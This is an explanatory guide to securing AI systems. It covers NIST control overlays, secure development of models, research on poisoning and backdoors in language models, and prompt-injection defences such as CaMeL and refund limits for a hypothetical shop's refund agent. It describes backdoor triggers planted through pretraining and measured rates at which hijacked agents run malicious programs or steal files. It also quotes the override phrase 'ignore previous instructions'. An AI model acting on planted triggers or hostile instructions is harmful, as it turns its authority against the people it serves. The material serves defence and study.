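Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on one's own data. NIST intends organisations to combine overlays where they need to. The shop would want the generative AI and agent overlays for its refund agent and the predictive AI overlay for its spam filter. The company that built the agent's model would use the overlay for developers.

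In an outline for a workshop in January 2026, NIST (2026) explained how it derives an overlay. It starts with the attacks in its 2025 taxonomy and looks for controls that would prevent each one or limit its effects. Next it identifies which of those controls the organisation should already have, and then it adapts the controls to the use case. Each entry lists the reference numbers of the attacks it addresses, so a company can trace a measure back to the threat.

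NIST pairs least privilege, for example, with poisoning of the training data and poisoning of the model itself. An attacker who takes over an account can poison only what that account can change, so narrow permissions reduce the damage. The pairing is incomplete, because least privilege also makes it harder to steal a model, and the outline lists no theft or extraction attack beside it. Elsewhere NIST pairs an enhancement against overload, SC-05(03), only with model extraction, although most of NIST's discussion of that enhancement is about corrupted data and runaway processing. A company should treat these early pairings as suggestions, and not conclude that a control is useless against an attack because NIST hasn't paired the two.

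NIST assumes that the AI system has moderate impact and that the organisation has already put the whole moderate baseline in place. This keeps the overlays short because they need not repeat ordinary measures such as managing passwords and backing up data. An overlay therefore adds to an existing security programme and cannot replace one. A small business that has never used SP 800-53 could adopt every AI-specific measure and still lose its customer records through an outdated server. NIST said it would revisit the assumption and invited suggestions for other ways to determine which controls an organisation already has.

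The overlay can include controls that are already in the baseline. NIST drafted eleven controls for the outline to show the intended level of detail, and five of them are in the moderate baseline. It kept those five because AI changes how an organisation should apply them.

### NIST's predictive-maintenance example

The outline has two scenarios for predictive AI. One is software that screens job applications. In the other, an AI model uses data from equipment sensors to predict failures and orders repairs before the equipment fails. The organisation then updates the model based on the maintenance the equipment actually needed. The model may run on the organisation's own computers or in another company's cloud.

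NIST describes the maintenance scenario in a few lines and writes the controls for predictive AI in general, so applying them to the scenario takes some interpretation. The table applies least privilege and two other controls to a hypothetical factory's pump maintenance model, at NIST's three stages of a model's life.

| Control | Training | Deployment | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-06, least privilege | The training software has its own account. It can read past sensor data and repair records and save a new model, and it has no other access | The software that runs the model can read live sensor data and order repairs, but cannot alter the model or see the training data | The monitoring software can read predictions but not change them. Staff withdraw permissions that the system no longer needs |
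| CM-02, baseline configuration | Engineers record the model's design, its settings, the data it learns from and the versions of its machine-learning software | NIST assigns no AI-specific guidance to this stage | Engineers record the new set-up after each update and compare it with the last approved one |
| SC-07(10), preventing exfiltration | NIST assigns no AI-specific guidance to this stage | The factory stops users from extracting the model's workings or its training data through the answers it gives | The factory tests for such leaks, more often if the data is sensitive or the pumps are critical |

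For least privilege, NIST mainly adds a suggestion that the programs that train, run and monitor a model each have their own identity. In practice, programs often share an account because it is quicker to set up. An attacker who takes over a shared account at the factory can both read the live data and corrupt the model, and the logs won't show which program made the change. NIST also expects permissions to change over a model's life. The factory's engineers might need broad access to the repair records while they build the model, but they have little reason to keep it for the next five years.

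A baseline configuration is an agreed record of how a system is set up. If the factory's model suddenly predicts twice as many failures, the record helps staff tell whether the pumps have got worse or someone has changed the software. NIST pairs the control with attacks that tamper with a model or teach it a wrong answer for chosen inputs. It wants the record to cover AI components that an ordinary inventory would miss, such as machine-learning libraries and the path the data takes to the model. The entry under deployment is blank, but the factory should already keep a record of the running system because CM-02 is in the moderate baseline. It would only lack NIST's advice on AI.

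Exfiltration means taking data out of a system without permission. Model extraction shows that an attacker can do this to an AI system without breaking in. A saboteur who worked out which readings the factory's model treats as healthy could feed it those readings while a pump overheated. NIST gives much the same reason for the control, which is that leaked information helps an attacker design a better attack.

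NIST leaves out the training stage on the grounds that exfiltration may do less harm then and that ordinary security may be enough to prevent it. This reasoning is questionable because the training data and the new model are in the same place during training, so an intruder could take both at once. A company with a valuable model should probably apply the control from the start, and the outline doesn't prevent that.

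Some of the other eight drafted controls address the risks of retraining a model on its own results. The factory retrains its model on repair records, so the model could learn from a false record, which a careless technician could enter as easily as a saboteur. Under SA-15(01), the factory would set quality measures, including some for the trustworthiness of the training data, and would not deploy a model that failed to meet them. CM-04 covers studying the effects of a change before making it. NIST recommends this even for minor changes because they can significantly alter a model's behavior. NIST also warns that uncontrolled retraining could overload the system even without an attacker.

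The three stages also overlap. NIST assigns the quality measures to training and deployment but not to maintenance, yet maintaining the factory's model means retraining it and deploying the result. The sensible reading is that every update goes through the checks for the first two stages again. Otherwise, a model could pass them when new and then drift for years.

In the cloud version, the factory can decide which of its own programs may query the model, but it can't set up accounts inside the supplier's systems. For several of the drafted controls, NIST assumes that in-house and outside developers use consistent methods. The factory can make that true only by choosing a supplier that uses such methods and commits to them in a contract.

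### How well an old catalogue fits AI

One objection to using SP 800-53 for AI is that NIST wrote it for software that does the same thing every time. An assessor can check a control on such software by looking at a setting, but nobody can read through an AI model's weights and confirm that it will refuse a fraudulent refund request.

Megas and colleagues write in a NIST publication that AI behaviour and vulnerabilities tend to be more opaque and harder to predict than those of other computer systems, and that the vulnerabilities are harder to find, verify and document. They add that some vulnerabilities are difficult to fix because they are inherent in the model or its training data.

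The case for reusing the SP 800-53 catalogue is that an AI system is mostly ordinary technology. In its account of the use cases, NIST argues that an AI system's security is closely tied to that of the computers and networks it runs on. Many organisations already use SP 800-53 and have people who know how to plan the controls and assess whether they work. A new catalogue for AI would make them apply two sets of rules to the same servers. NIST can also adapt the existing controls where they don't fit, by rewording them, filling in the values they leave open or adding advice.

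NIST's controls are well suited to the systems around the model. For example, an organization can definitively check whether its training software can read the payroll database, and AI doesn't make that harder. NIST's existing catalogue, SP 800-53, also still has controls that are useful for AI. Besides the eleven controls drafted for the overlay, NIST lists 48 more that it may include. These include tracing where components came from, accepting inputs only from trusted sources, and differential privacy, all of which were already in the catalogue.

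A control fits less well when it depends on telling good inputs from bad ones. For SI-03(08), NIST recommends screening inputs for hidden system commands, much as web developers screen for SQL injection. That could work well at the factory, where a temperature reading is a number within a known range, so anything that looks like a command is suspicious. But the refund agent receives ordinary English. "My refund was approved last week, please send it" may come from an honest customer or a fraudster, and no screening rule can determine which from the sentence alone.

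The quality measures required by SA-15(01) have a related weakness, because a model with a well-made backdoor can pass every accuracy test the factory sets. They are still worth having because they should catch crude poisoning and accidental errors.

NIST has so far drafted eleven controls with new material on AI, but it put that material in the discussion and left every requirement unchanged. Only in RA-05 does it suggest how to fill in a value that the control leaves open. RA-05 requires organisations to scan for vulnerabilities at a frequency they choose, and NIST suggests scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data path, and at intervals that depend on the risk. Six of the eleven controls are outside the moderate baseline, so adopting them may add requirements an organisation would not otherwise have. A company could ignore the AI advice in the other five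 and still meet their requirements.

That may change, since the outline is early and NIST asked whether it should write controls that SP 800-53 lacks. On the present evidence, the objection applies to the model but not to most of the system. A company can use the catalogue with some confidence for accounts, records, networks and logs, but a completed set of controls doesn't prove that the model will behave as intended. The predictive overlay, which NIST chose to write first, is the easiest case for the catalogue. The volume on agents will be a much harder test, because agents read text from strangers and act on it.

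### The schedule and what to use now

That volume may not appear for some time. In January 2026, NIST planned to issue drafts of the overview and the predictive AI volume by the government's third fiscal quarter, which ended on 30 June, and drafts of the other volumes during 2026 and 2027. It planned to finish the series in 2027, "pending available resources".

NIST missed the first deadline for the drafts. When it updated the project page on 20 October 2026, almost four months later, the page had a concept paper from August 2025 and the January outline, but neither of the promised volumes. The latest change listed was the new name. NIST could still finish in 2027, but it would have to work much faster on the remaining drafts than it has on the first ones, and each needs time for public comment.

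The delay may help with agents. The outline takes its attacks from the 2025 taxonomy, but the agent volume can use the fuller material in NIST's November draft if it comes out after the final edition or its pairings are revised later.

In the meantime, a company can follow NIST's method itself by taking the threats from its threat model, looking for controls that would prevent them or limit the damage, and writing down what each control means for its system. The table does this for the refund agent. All the controls appear in NIST's outline for predictive AI, either among the eleven drafted or on the list of candidates, but the pairings and the measures are only an illustration.

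| Threat to the refund agent | Controls to start from | What the shop might do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection to get refunds | AC-06, least privilege; AU-06, audit record review | Let the agent refund only small amounts, and have an employee review the refunds every day |
| Prompt injection to get data | AC-03, access enforcement; SI-15, output filtering | Let the agent look up only the sender's orders, and block replies that contain anyone else's details |
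| Ordinary break-in | The moderate baseline, including RA-05, vulnerability scanning | Update its software promptly and protect staff accounts and payment keys |
| Tampered model or add-on | SR-04, provenance; SR-11, component authenticity | Find out where each component came from and check that nobody has altered it |
| Overload | SC-05, denial-of-service protection; SI-17, fail-safe procedures | Limit how many emails it processes per sender, and pass the rest to staff |
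| Extraction of instructions | SC-07(10), preventing exfiltration | Test whether customers can get the agent to repeat its instructions |

The measures in the first two rows don't depend on the model recognising an attack. If the payment software refuses any refund above £50, it doesn't matter how persuasive the email was. The most useful way to apply an old catalogue of controls to an unpredictable model is to put the requirement on the ordinary software around it, where someone can check it.

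The shop has much less control over the fourth row. It can ask where the model came from, but the supplier knows what data went into the model and who had access to it, and may not want to tell a small customer.

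## Securing training data, code and suppliers

The shop can limit its refund agent's actions, but other people decided what the underlying model learned and who could change it before it reached the shop. Nobody can check a finished model's weights the way they would check source code, so a reviewer also has to look at how the developer made the model.

NIST's general guide to developing secure software is the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), Special Publication 800-218, last updated to version 1.1 in February 2022. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), published as SP 800-218A, adapts the framework to AI. This profile covers gathering data, training and testing a model, and building the model into other software, but not running the finished system. It is for companies that make models,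 companies that build products on them, and customers. The refund agent involves all three, since a supplier makes the model, a developer builds the agent around it, and the shop uses the result.

### What the AI profile adds

NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* page sorts the practices into four groups. The table gives one ordinary task from each group and what Booth and colleagues add for AI. A training pipeline is the chain of programs that prepares the data and trains the model.

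| Group | Ordinary software task | AI task added |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the organisation | Separate and protect the computers used for development, testing and release | Restrict access to training pipelines and stored models, and watch both for suspicious activity |
| Protect the software | Give access to code only to the people and programs that need it | Do the same for model weights and training data, and store the two separately |
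| Produce well-secured software | Check that components from outside meet the company's security requirements | Check the origin and integrity of outside models and datasets, and scan them for malicious content |
| Respond to vulnerabilities | Plan and carry out a response to each flaw | Decide in advance when to stop using a model or return to an older version |

Most of the additions extend tasks that software companies already have. Six tasks are new, and four of those concern data. In ordinary software, data is mainly what the program works on, but in AI it also determines how the program behaves.

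The last row of the table matters more for AI because flaws can be much harder to repair. A programmer might fix an ordinary software flaw in an afternoon, but removing something a model has learned can mean retraining it. Booth and colleagues therefore suggest being ready to stop using a model at any time and carry on by other means.

Booth and colleagues rate each task high, medium or low priority and expect companies to adapt the list. They also ask companies to document which parts of a model their secure practices don't cover. Customers could learn a lot from that document if suppliers share it.

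NIST published a draft revision of the parent framework, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), on 17 December 2025 in response to an executive order, with comments due by 30 January 2026. The draft adds a practice on continually improving the development process and another on reliable updates. NIST would prefer customers to control these updates. The update practice would suit AI well, because a supplier that runs a model on its own computers can replace it overnight. NIST planned to finish by 31 March 2026, but its SSDF page still listed version 1.1 as the final text after an update on 13 April. A contract that cites the framework should therefore name the version.

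### Where the data came from and whether anyone changed it

A developer needs to know who produced a dataset (its provenance) and whether anyone has altered it since. To detect alterations, the developer computes a hash when the data arrives, stores it where people who can edit the data can't reach it, and computes it again just before training. The two hashes will differ if even one character has changed. Comparing them doesn't detect poisoning that happened before the data arrived.

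Provenance records show where each part of a dataset came from, when it was collected and what was done to it before it arrived. Booth and colleagues want developers to verify this information before training, and to look for signs of poisoning with methods such as filtering and anomaly detection, which searches for items unlike the rest. They also ask developers to record which data has an unknown origin. A buyer learns more from that record than from a general assurance, even if it lists half the dataset.

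When a dataset is a list of web addresses, an attacker may change a page after it goes on the list. If the list's publisher includes a hash for each page, developers can drop any page that no longer matches its hash. They will also lose pages whose owners only corrected a typo, but this loss is small.

Data can be untrustworthy even when you know where it came from. The shop knows exactly who wrote its old customer emails, and some of those people were trying to cheat it.

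### How little poison is enough

Filtering out poisoned data would be easier if attackers needed a lot of it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much poisoned data an attack needs during pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of general text. The team came from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute.

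The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model normally got about 20 tokens, or word fragments, of text per parameter, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text. Each contained ordinary writing, then a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

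The researchers tested each model on 300 text excerpts, with and without the trigger, and measured the output's perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 poisoned documents in the training data, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the models still wrote normally without it. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the tokens in the largest model's training data.

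Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data. If that were true, a developer would gain protection just by collecting more clean text. The table applies this assumption to models of different sizes, using the share that worked on the smallest model, 0.0035%. The last row is a hypothetical model far larger than any in the study.

| Training text | Poisoned documents needed if the percentage counts | Poisoned documents needed if the number counts |
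|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 250 | 250 |
| 260 billion tokens | About 5,400 | 250 |
| 10 trillion tokens | About 208,000 | 250 |

One person could put 250 poisoned pages on the web, but finding them in the training data is much harder. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest model in the study was trained on about 260 million documents, and roughly one in a million was poisoned. A filter that wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand would flag about 260,000 clean documents, and the developer would still have to separate the poisoned ones from them.

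Filters are still useful, because one that removes 95% of poisoned documents forces the attacker to plant 5,000 to get 250 through. Anthropic also argues that the finding helps defenders more than attackers, whose main difficulty has always been getting text into a training set at all. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. But getting text in may be easier than this suggests. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of one common training dataset.

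The study is less informative about how much harm an attacker could do. Teaching a refund agent to pay out whenever it sees a secret phrase would do more harm than making it write gibberish, but it may also take more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues did teach an existing model to switch from English to German, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than the percentage. They also used fine-tuning to make models comply with harmful requests containing a trigger, and increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. But they did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

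In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a program of the attacker's choosing. When 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned, the largest agent tried to run the program at least once in 32 attempts for 93% of test prompts with one kind of trigger, and for about 10% with another. The agent did about as well as a clean one on ordinary tests, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

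However, 0.1% of that training text was about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents and the weaker trigger, the success rate fell from 20% of prompts to 1.4%. This result comes from a single training run, and they did not test the stronger trigger with so few poisoned documents, but it suggests that 250 documents would not give an attacker reliable control of an agent. More worryingly, success with the stronger trigger rose from 13% in the smallest model to 93% in the largest, and commercial models are far larger still.

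Later training sometimes removes a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 90 of 4,500 examples of refusals during fine-tuning was enough to plant one. A further round of training on clean data, which taught the model to prefer some answers over others, disabled it. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell why one backdoor survived and the other didn't. A supplier's claim that later training would have removed any poison is therefore not a reliable assurance.

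### Model files that run code

Poisoned data affects what a model learns, but a model file can also run malicious code on the computer that opens it. Many developers have saved models with pickle, a general-purpose Python file format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and those instructions can call other functions on the computer. A hostile file could rebuild the model correctly and also send the user's passwords to a stranger as it loads.

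The simplest protection is a format such as safetensors, which stores only the model's weights and a description of how to arrange them, so opening the file doesn't run any code from it. If a model comes only as a pickle file, the developer can open it on a computer with no stored passwords or network connection, save the weights in the safer format, and move only the new file. Scanning the pickle file first is worthwhile, but a scanner can miss attacks it wasn't built to detect. Any code that comes with a model needs the same review as other outside code.

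Booth and colleagues ask developers only to consider safer ways of saving models, as part of a low-priority task. That priority seems too low for a team that downloads free models, since choosing a safer format usually takes little effort. They do give high priority to scanning and testing outside models before use, which addresses part of the same risk.

None of this says anything about the model's behaviour. Weights with a backdoor fit into a safetensors file as easily as clean ones.

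### Component lists and signatures

When someone discovers a poisoned dataset or a flaw in a popular software library, companies have to work out whether they are affected. A software bill of materials gives them a list to search. Two common formats for these lists, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and data. Booth and colleagues recommend tracking the origin of a model, its components and its derivatives, as well as the libraries and pipelines used to build it. They only ask companies to consider disclosing where the training data came from, although this is the hardest part for customers to find out on their own.

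When a developer fine-tunes or compresses a model, the new file has a different hash, which can't be used to identify the original. The list therefore has to record each derivative's parent model, or a warning about the parent won't reach people who use the derivative.

For the refund agent, the list would include the model's exact version, the standing instructions, the software libraries and the connection to the payment system. It would also include any dataset the developer used for fine-tuning or testing, with its hash.

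A list is only useful if the files match it, and digital signatures help to establish that. The maker's software computes a file's hash and uses a secret key to turn it into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. A bare hash on a download page gives less protection, because an intruder who replaces the file can replace the hash too. For the same reason, the buyer should get the public key from somewhere other than the download page.

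Booth and colleagues recommend hashing or signing a model, its components and its documentation, and signing later changes to the model. A valid signature proves only the model's origin. It would not reveal that a supplier had unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data.

### What the refund agent's developer can find out

The developer can do all of this for its own code but very little of it for the model. The supplier runs the model on its own computers, so the developer never receives a file to scan or a signature to check. Booth and colleagues suggest an agreement that sets out who is responsible for each task and how each party will attest that it has met its obligations. US government agencies have asked their software suppliers for similar attestations.

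| What to ask the supplier | Evidence worth accepting | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the training data come from, and how much of it has no known origin? | A breakdown by source that includes the unknown part | Whether any of the web text contained poison |
| Did you train the model on your customers' messages? | A specific answer in the contract | Whether the answer is true, unless an outsider audits it |
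| Who can change the model, and will you tell us first? | A fixed version number, a notice period and records of who approved changes | Whether the model that answers today is the version named |
| How did you look for backdoors? | A report by an outside tester that names the version, the methods and the failures | Triggers that nobody thought to try |
| What will you do if you find a problem? | A deadline for telling customers, and an older version to return to | Problems the supplier hasn't noticed |

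A supplier's statement that it "follows SP 800-218A" is weak evidence, because companies may leave out tasks they judge irrelevant. A list of the tasks the supplier carries out and those it omits, signed by someone with authority to commit the company, would be better. A small customer may receive only a standard document, but it can still compare documents from several suppliers and prefer the supplier whose document answers more of its questions.

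The developer could instead download a model and run it itself. It could then check the file, keep the version fixed and be sure that nobody had swapped it. But it would probably learn no more about the training data, and it would have to secure the computers that run the model. The added control is likely not worth the extra work for a shop with one programmer.

The developer can do some of the work without the supplier. It can keep a few hundred test emails, including known tricks, and run them through the model whenever the supplier changes it. Booth and colleagues recommend retesting whenever someone retrains a model or adds new sources of data. These tests should reveal whether the model has become easier to trick, but they won't reveal a secret phrase. If the developer fine-tunes the model on old emails, an employee should first check them for planted text. The developer could instead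 use examples written by staff.

That leaves the possibility of a backdoor that neither the supplier nor the developer knows about. Hu and colleagues conclude that, because nobody can guarantee clean data, checking an agent's actions before they take effect is more practical. The shop's limit on refunds is one such check, and it works against both backdoors and hostile emails.

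## Designing AI agents to limit the damage from hostile instructions

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, but programmers solved SQL injection years ago with the parameterised query. The programmer sends the database a command with a blank in it and separately supplies the web form's text to fill it. The database treats that text as a value, whatever it contains, so this one change by the software's maker stops the whole class of attack.

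Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands separate from values, because a database handles the two differently. Nobody has an equivalent defence for language models, which read both as one stream of text and only predict what comes next. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025, that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it leads developers to expect such a defence.

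Developers can mark outside text as data, train models to prioritize the developer's instructions, or scan for attacks. David C thinks these measures make attacks harder, but is wary of any product whose seller claims it can stop them. Blocking the phrase "ignore previous instructions" is especially weak because an attacker can keep rewording it.

David C suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. The refund agent is allowed to issue refunds but its customers aren't, so a dishonest customer has to trick the agent into issuing one. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". Developers should therefore assume that an attacker may get direct use of every tool the agent has, and keep the damage that could follow to a tolerable level. If they can't, a language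 model may be the wrong choice for the job.

### How often hijacking works

In January 2025 CAISI, the NIST centre that tests AI models, measured how easily an attacker could hijack an agent through text it reads. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the tests, which used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces built by researchers at ETH Zurich. The agent gets an ordinary task, such as dealing with email, and comes across data containing an attacker's instructions. The hijacking succeeds if the agent carries them out. The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models best at resisting such attacks.

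The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. Testers from the centre and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks specifically for this model, using some of the tasks in AgentDojo's office environment, and tried them on other tasks there. The best one worked 81% of the time, so the earlier rate had been low mostly because the old attacks were weak. The new attacks also worked in the travel, banking and Slack environments, which they had not been designed for.

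Repeating an attack also made it more likely to succeed. The centre tried attacks for five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, success within 25 tries would have been practically certain, so some of the attacks must have failed almost every time. The average also doesn't reflect how much harm each task would do. Attempts to run a malicious program often succeeded, and they were serious because such a program can give an attacker a foothold for further attacks.

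Newer models resist hostile instructions better, though unevenly. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They hijacked every model at least once but succeeded far more often against some than others, and more capable models were not always safer. Attacks that worked on a robust model often worked on weaker ones, while the reverse was less likely. Buyers can therefore reduce their risk somewhat by choosing a model with a good record of resisting attacks.

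An agent's vulnerability to hostile instructions depends on its environment as well as the model. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported Anthropic's test results for Claude Opus 4.6, in which all 200 attempts to hijack the model with such instructions failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, which extra safeguards reduced to 57.1%.

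Claude Opus 5, a later model, did much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers failed in all 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for its predecessor. Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on an outside benchmark for indirect prompt injection.

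This is real progress, and it weakens the most pessimistic reading of David C's argument. But no failures in 129 scenarios is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%, and in adaptive tests, attackers who know the defence and work against it have defeated many published defences. The acceptable failure rate depends on how many attacks arrive and how much damage each successful one does.

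### Least privilege and the refund limit

Suppose, for illustration, that the refund agent receives 10 hostile emails a day and 1% of them succeed. Over a year, about 36 of 3,650 hostile emails would succeed. The table compares two improvements, assuming that the agent pays the largest refund it can each time.

| Design | Successes a year | Loss a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% success rate, $5,000 refund limit | About 36 | About $180,000 |
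| 0.5% success rate, $5,000 refund limit | About 18 | About $90,000 |
| 1% success rate, $50 refund limit | About 36 | About $1,800 |

Cutting the limit takes a change to the payment software and saves nearly twice as much as halving the success rate, which might take a better model or months of work. To match that saving by improving the model alone, the shop would have to bring the success rate down to one in 10,000.

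Actual losses at the higher limit would be smaller than estimated, because a customer can't get $5,000 back on a $30 order. The comparison also assumes that attackers don't change their behavior. If one of them posted a working email online and the shop began to receive 1,000 hostile emails a day, the $50 limit would again allow losses of about $180,000 a year. The shop therefore also needs a limit on refunds per customer and a limit on total daily refunds, after which the agent stops paying and an employee reviews the requests. The payment software, not the agent's standing instructions, has to enforce all of these limits.

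None of this protects customers' data. For that, David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading a customer's email could then look up only that customer's orders. Because anyone can forge a sender's address, the shop would need to verify the customer with a login or a one-time code before the agent opened an order. Applied strictly, the rule would also stop the agent from paying refunds, since customers can't approve their own. The $50 limit is an exception for amounts the shop can afford to lose.

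Systems also need to check an agent's permissions each time it uses them. ASD's ACSC, Australia's cyber security centre, makes this point in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a guide it wrote with CISA, the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026) announced the guide on 1 May. In one scenario, similar to the online shop, an organisation lets an agent handle support requests, adds another company's scheduling component without reviewing it properly, and checks permissions only when the system starts. An attacker who takes over the component can use those old permissions to reach customer accounts, then move to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

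### Separating planning from reading

Least privilege limits what each tool can do. A developer can also prevent hostile text from determining which tools the agent uses. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They describe six ways to enforce this, each of which restricts the agent's freedom to act.

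| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Get the model to pick the wrong action from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any outside data | Change the content of an action, such as the wording of an email |
| Map-reduce | Separate models without harmful tools each read one document and return a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged |
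| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools; another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Supply a false value, such as the wrong address |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program first, and ordinary software runs it | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the removal |

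Context minimisation defends against attacks by the user. If someone asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds instructions to offer a huge discount, the system can turn the request into a database search, delete the message, and let the model write its reply from the search results alone.

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It combines the dual-model and code patterns and adds checks on where data may go. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to find a supplier's latest email and send the invoice in it to the shop's accountant.

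1. A privileged model reads the employee's request, and nothing else, and writes a short program to find the email, extract the invoice and send it to the accountant.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the invoice in a set form. The privileged model never sees what it returns.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each piece of data with its source and who may read it. CaMeL's designers call these labels capabilities.
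4. Before each use of a tool, the software compares the labels with rules that the developer wrote for that tool, and blocks anything the rules don't allow.

An instruction in the supplier's email to forward every invoice to a stranger has no effect, because the program is already written and has no such step. This protection doesn't depend on either model noticing the attack. However, the guarantee covers only the assistant's actions, not the accuracy of the data. An attacker could still put false bank details in the invoice, and CaMeL would deliver it to an accountant who might pay it.

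Using OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, with no successful injections of the kind it is meant to stop, while the benchmark's undefended agent completed 84% (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*). CaMeL also needed nearly three times as much text going into and out of the models, which makes it slower and more expensive. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports a lower completion rate of 67%.

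The guarantee has gaps that the designers partly acknowledged. It assumes the user's request is honest, so it fails if someone tricks the user into pasting in hostile text. Information can also leak indirectly. In Tallam and Miller's example, a program fetches a web page as many times as some secret number, so anyone who can see the page's access log can learn the number by counting the visits. And someone has to write correct rules for every tool, which gets difficult in a company with hundreds of them.

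AgentDojo probably makes CaMeL look more practical than it is. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of the benchmark's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan partway through, although real work often requires this. A programming agent that finds a missing component, for example, has to read the error message and try something else, but CaMeL fixes its plan before it reads anything. *AgentDyn* (2026) tests agents on 60 open-ended tasks in which they have to adapt to what they find. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any model tested. No attacks on CaMeL succeeded either, but this is weak evidence of security because it completed no tasks.

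Xiang and colleagues would let agents revise their plans and use another model to judge whether each revision is safe. To make that model harder to trick, they would show it only a short, structured description of the proposed change, not the web page or email that prompted it. This seems a sensible compromise, but it gives up some of CaMeL's certainty because an attacker may still find a harmful change that looks innocent.

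A simpler option is to leave the agent unchanged and have ordinary software check each action against a list of rules, as Progent does. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with a small open model and found that it cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they designed specifically against Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. They tried only one such attack on one weak model, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. Most tests of these newer defences still use attacks that predate the defence, including the test that produced the 11% figure for Claude.

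CaMeL doesn't suit the refund agent well, because the customer's email is both the request and the untrusted text. The privileged model therefore has no trusted user's request to plan from. But the shop's refunds follow a routine, so a programmer can write the plan once, in advance. A model without tools reads the email and returns an order number and one reason from a fixed list, such as "never arrived" or "faulty". Ordinary code then looks up the order, checks the price, the delivery record and the customer's past refunds, and decides whether to give a refund. The sender of a hostile email can now do little more than falsely claim that a parcel never came, as dishonest customers could always do with a human clerk.

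### Human approval

ASD's ACSC and its partners want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need a person's approval. They suggest sorting actions by how likely each is to go wrong, how much harm it could do and whether it can be undone. For the shop, refunds above $50 and changes to a customer's address before a delivery would need approval.

When an agent asks permission for every step, its users learn to click without reading. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agents and identity, compares the problem to an attack in which criminals send someone login requests until the person taps "approve" to make them stop. Tallam and Miller would let an agent do harmless reading after a basic check, ask for a quick confirmation of changes within the user's own files, and keep the strictest approval for actions that are irreversible or visible to outsiders,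 such as payments.

A hijacked agent could write a convincing summary of why a refund is due, so the employee who approves refunds should not have to rely on what the agent writes. The approval screen should take the price, delivery record and refund history directly from the shop's database, and show the customer's email separately as the customer's version of events.

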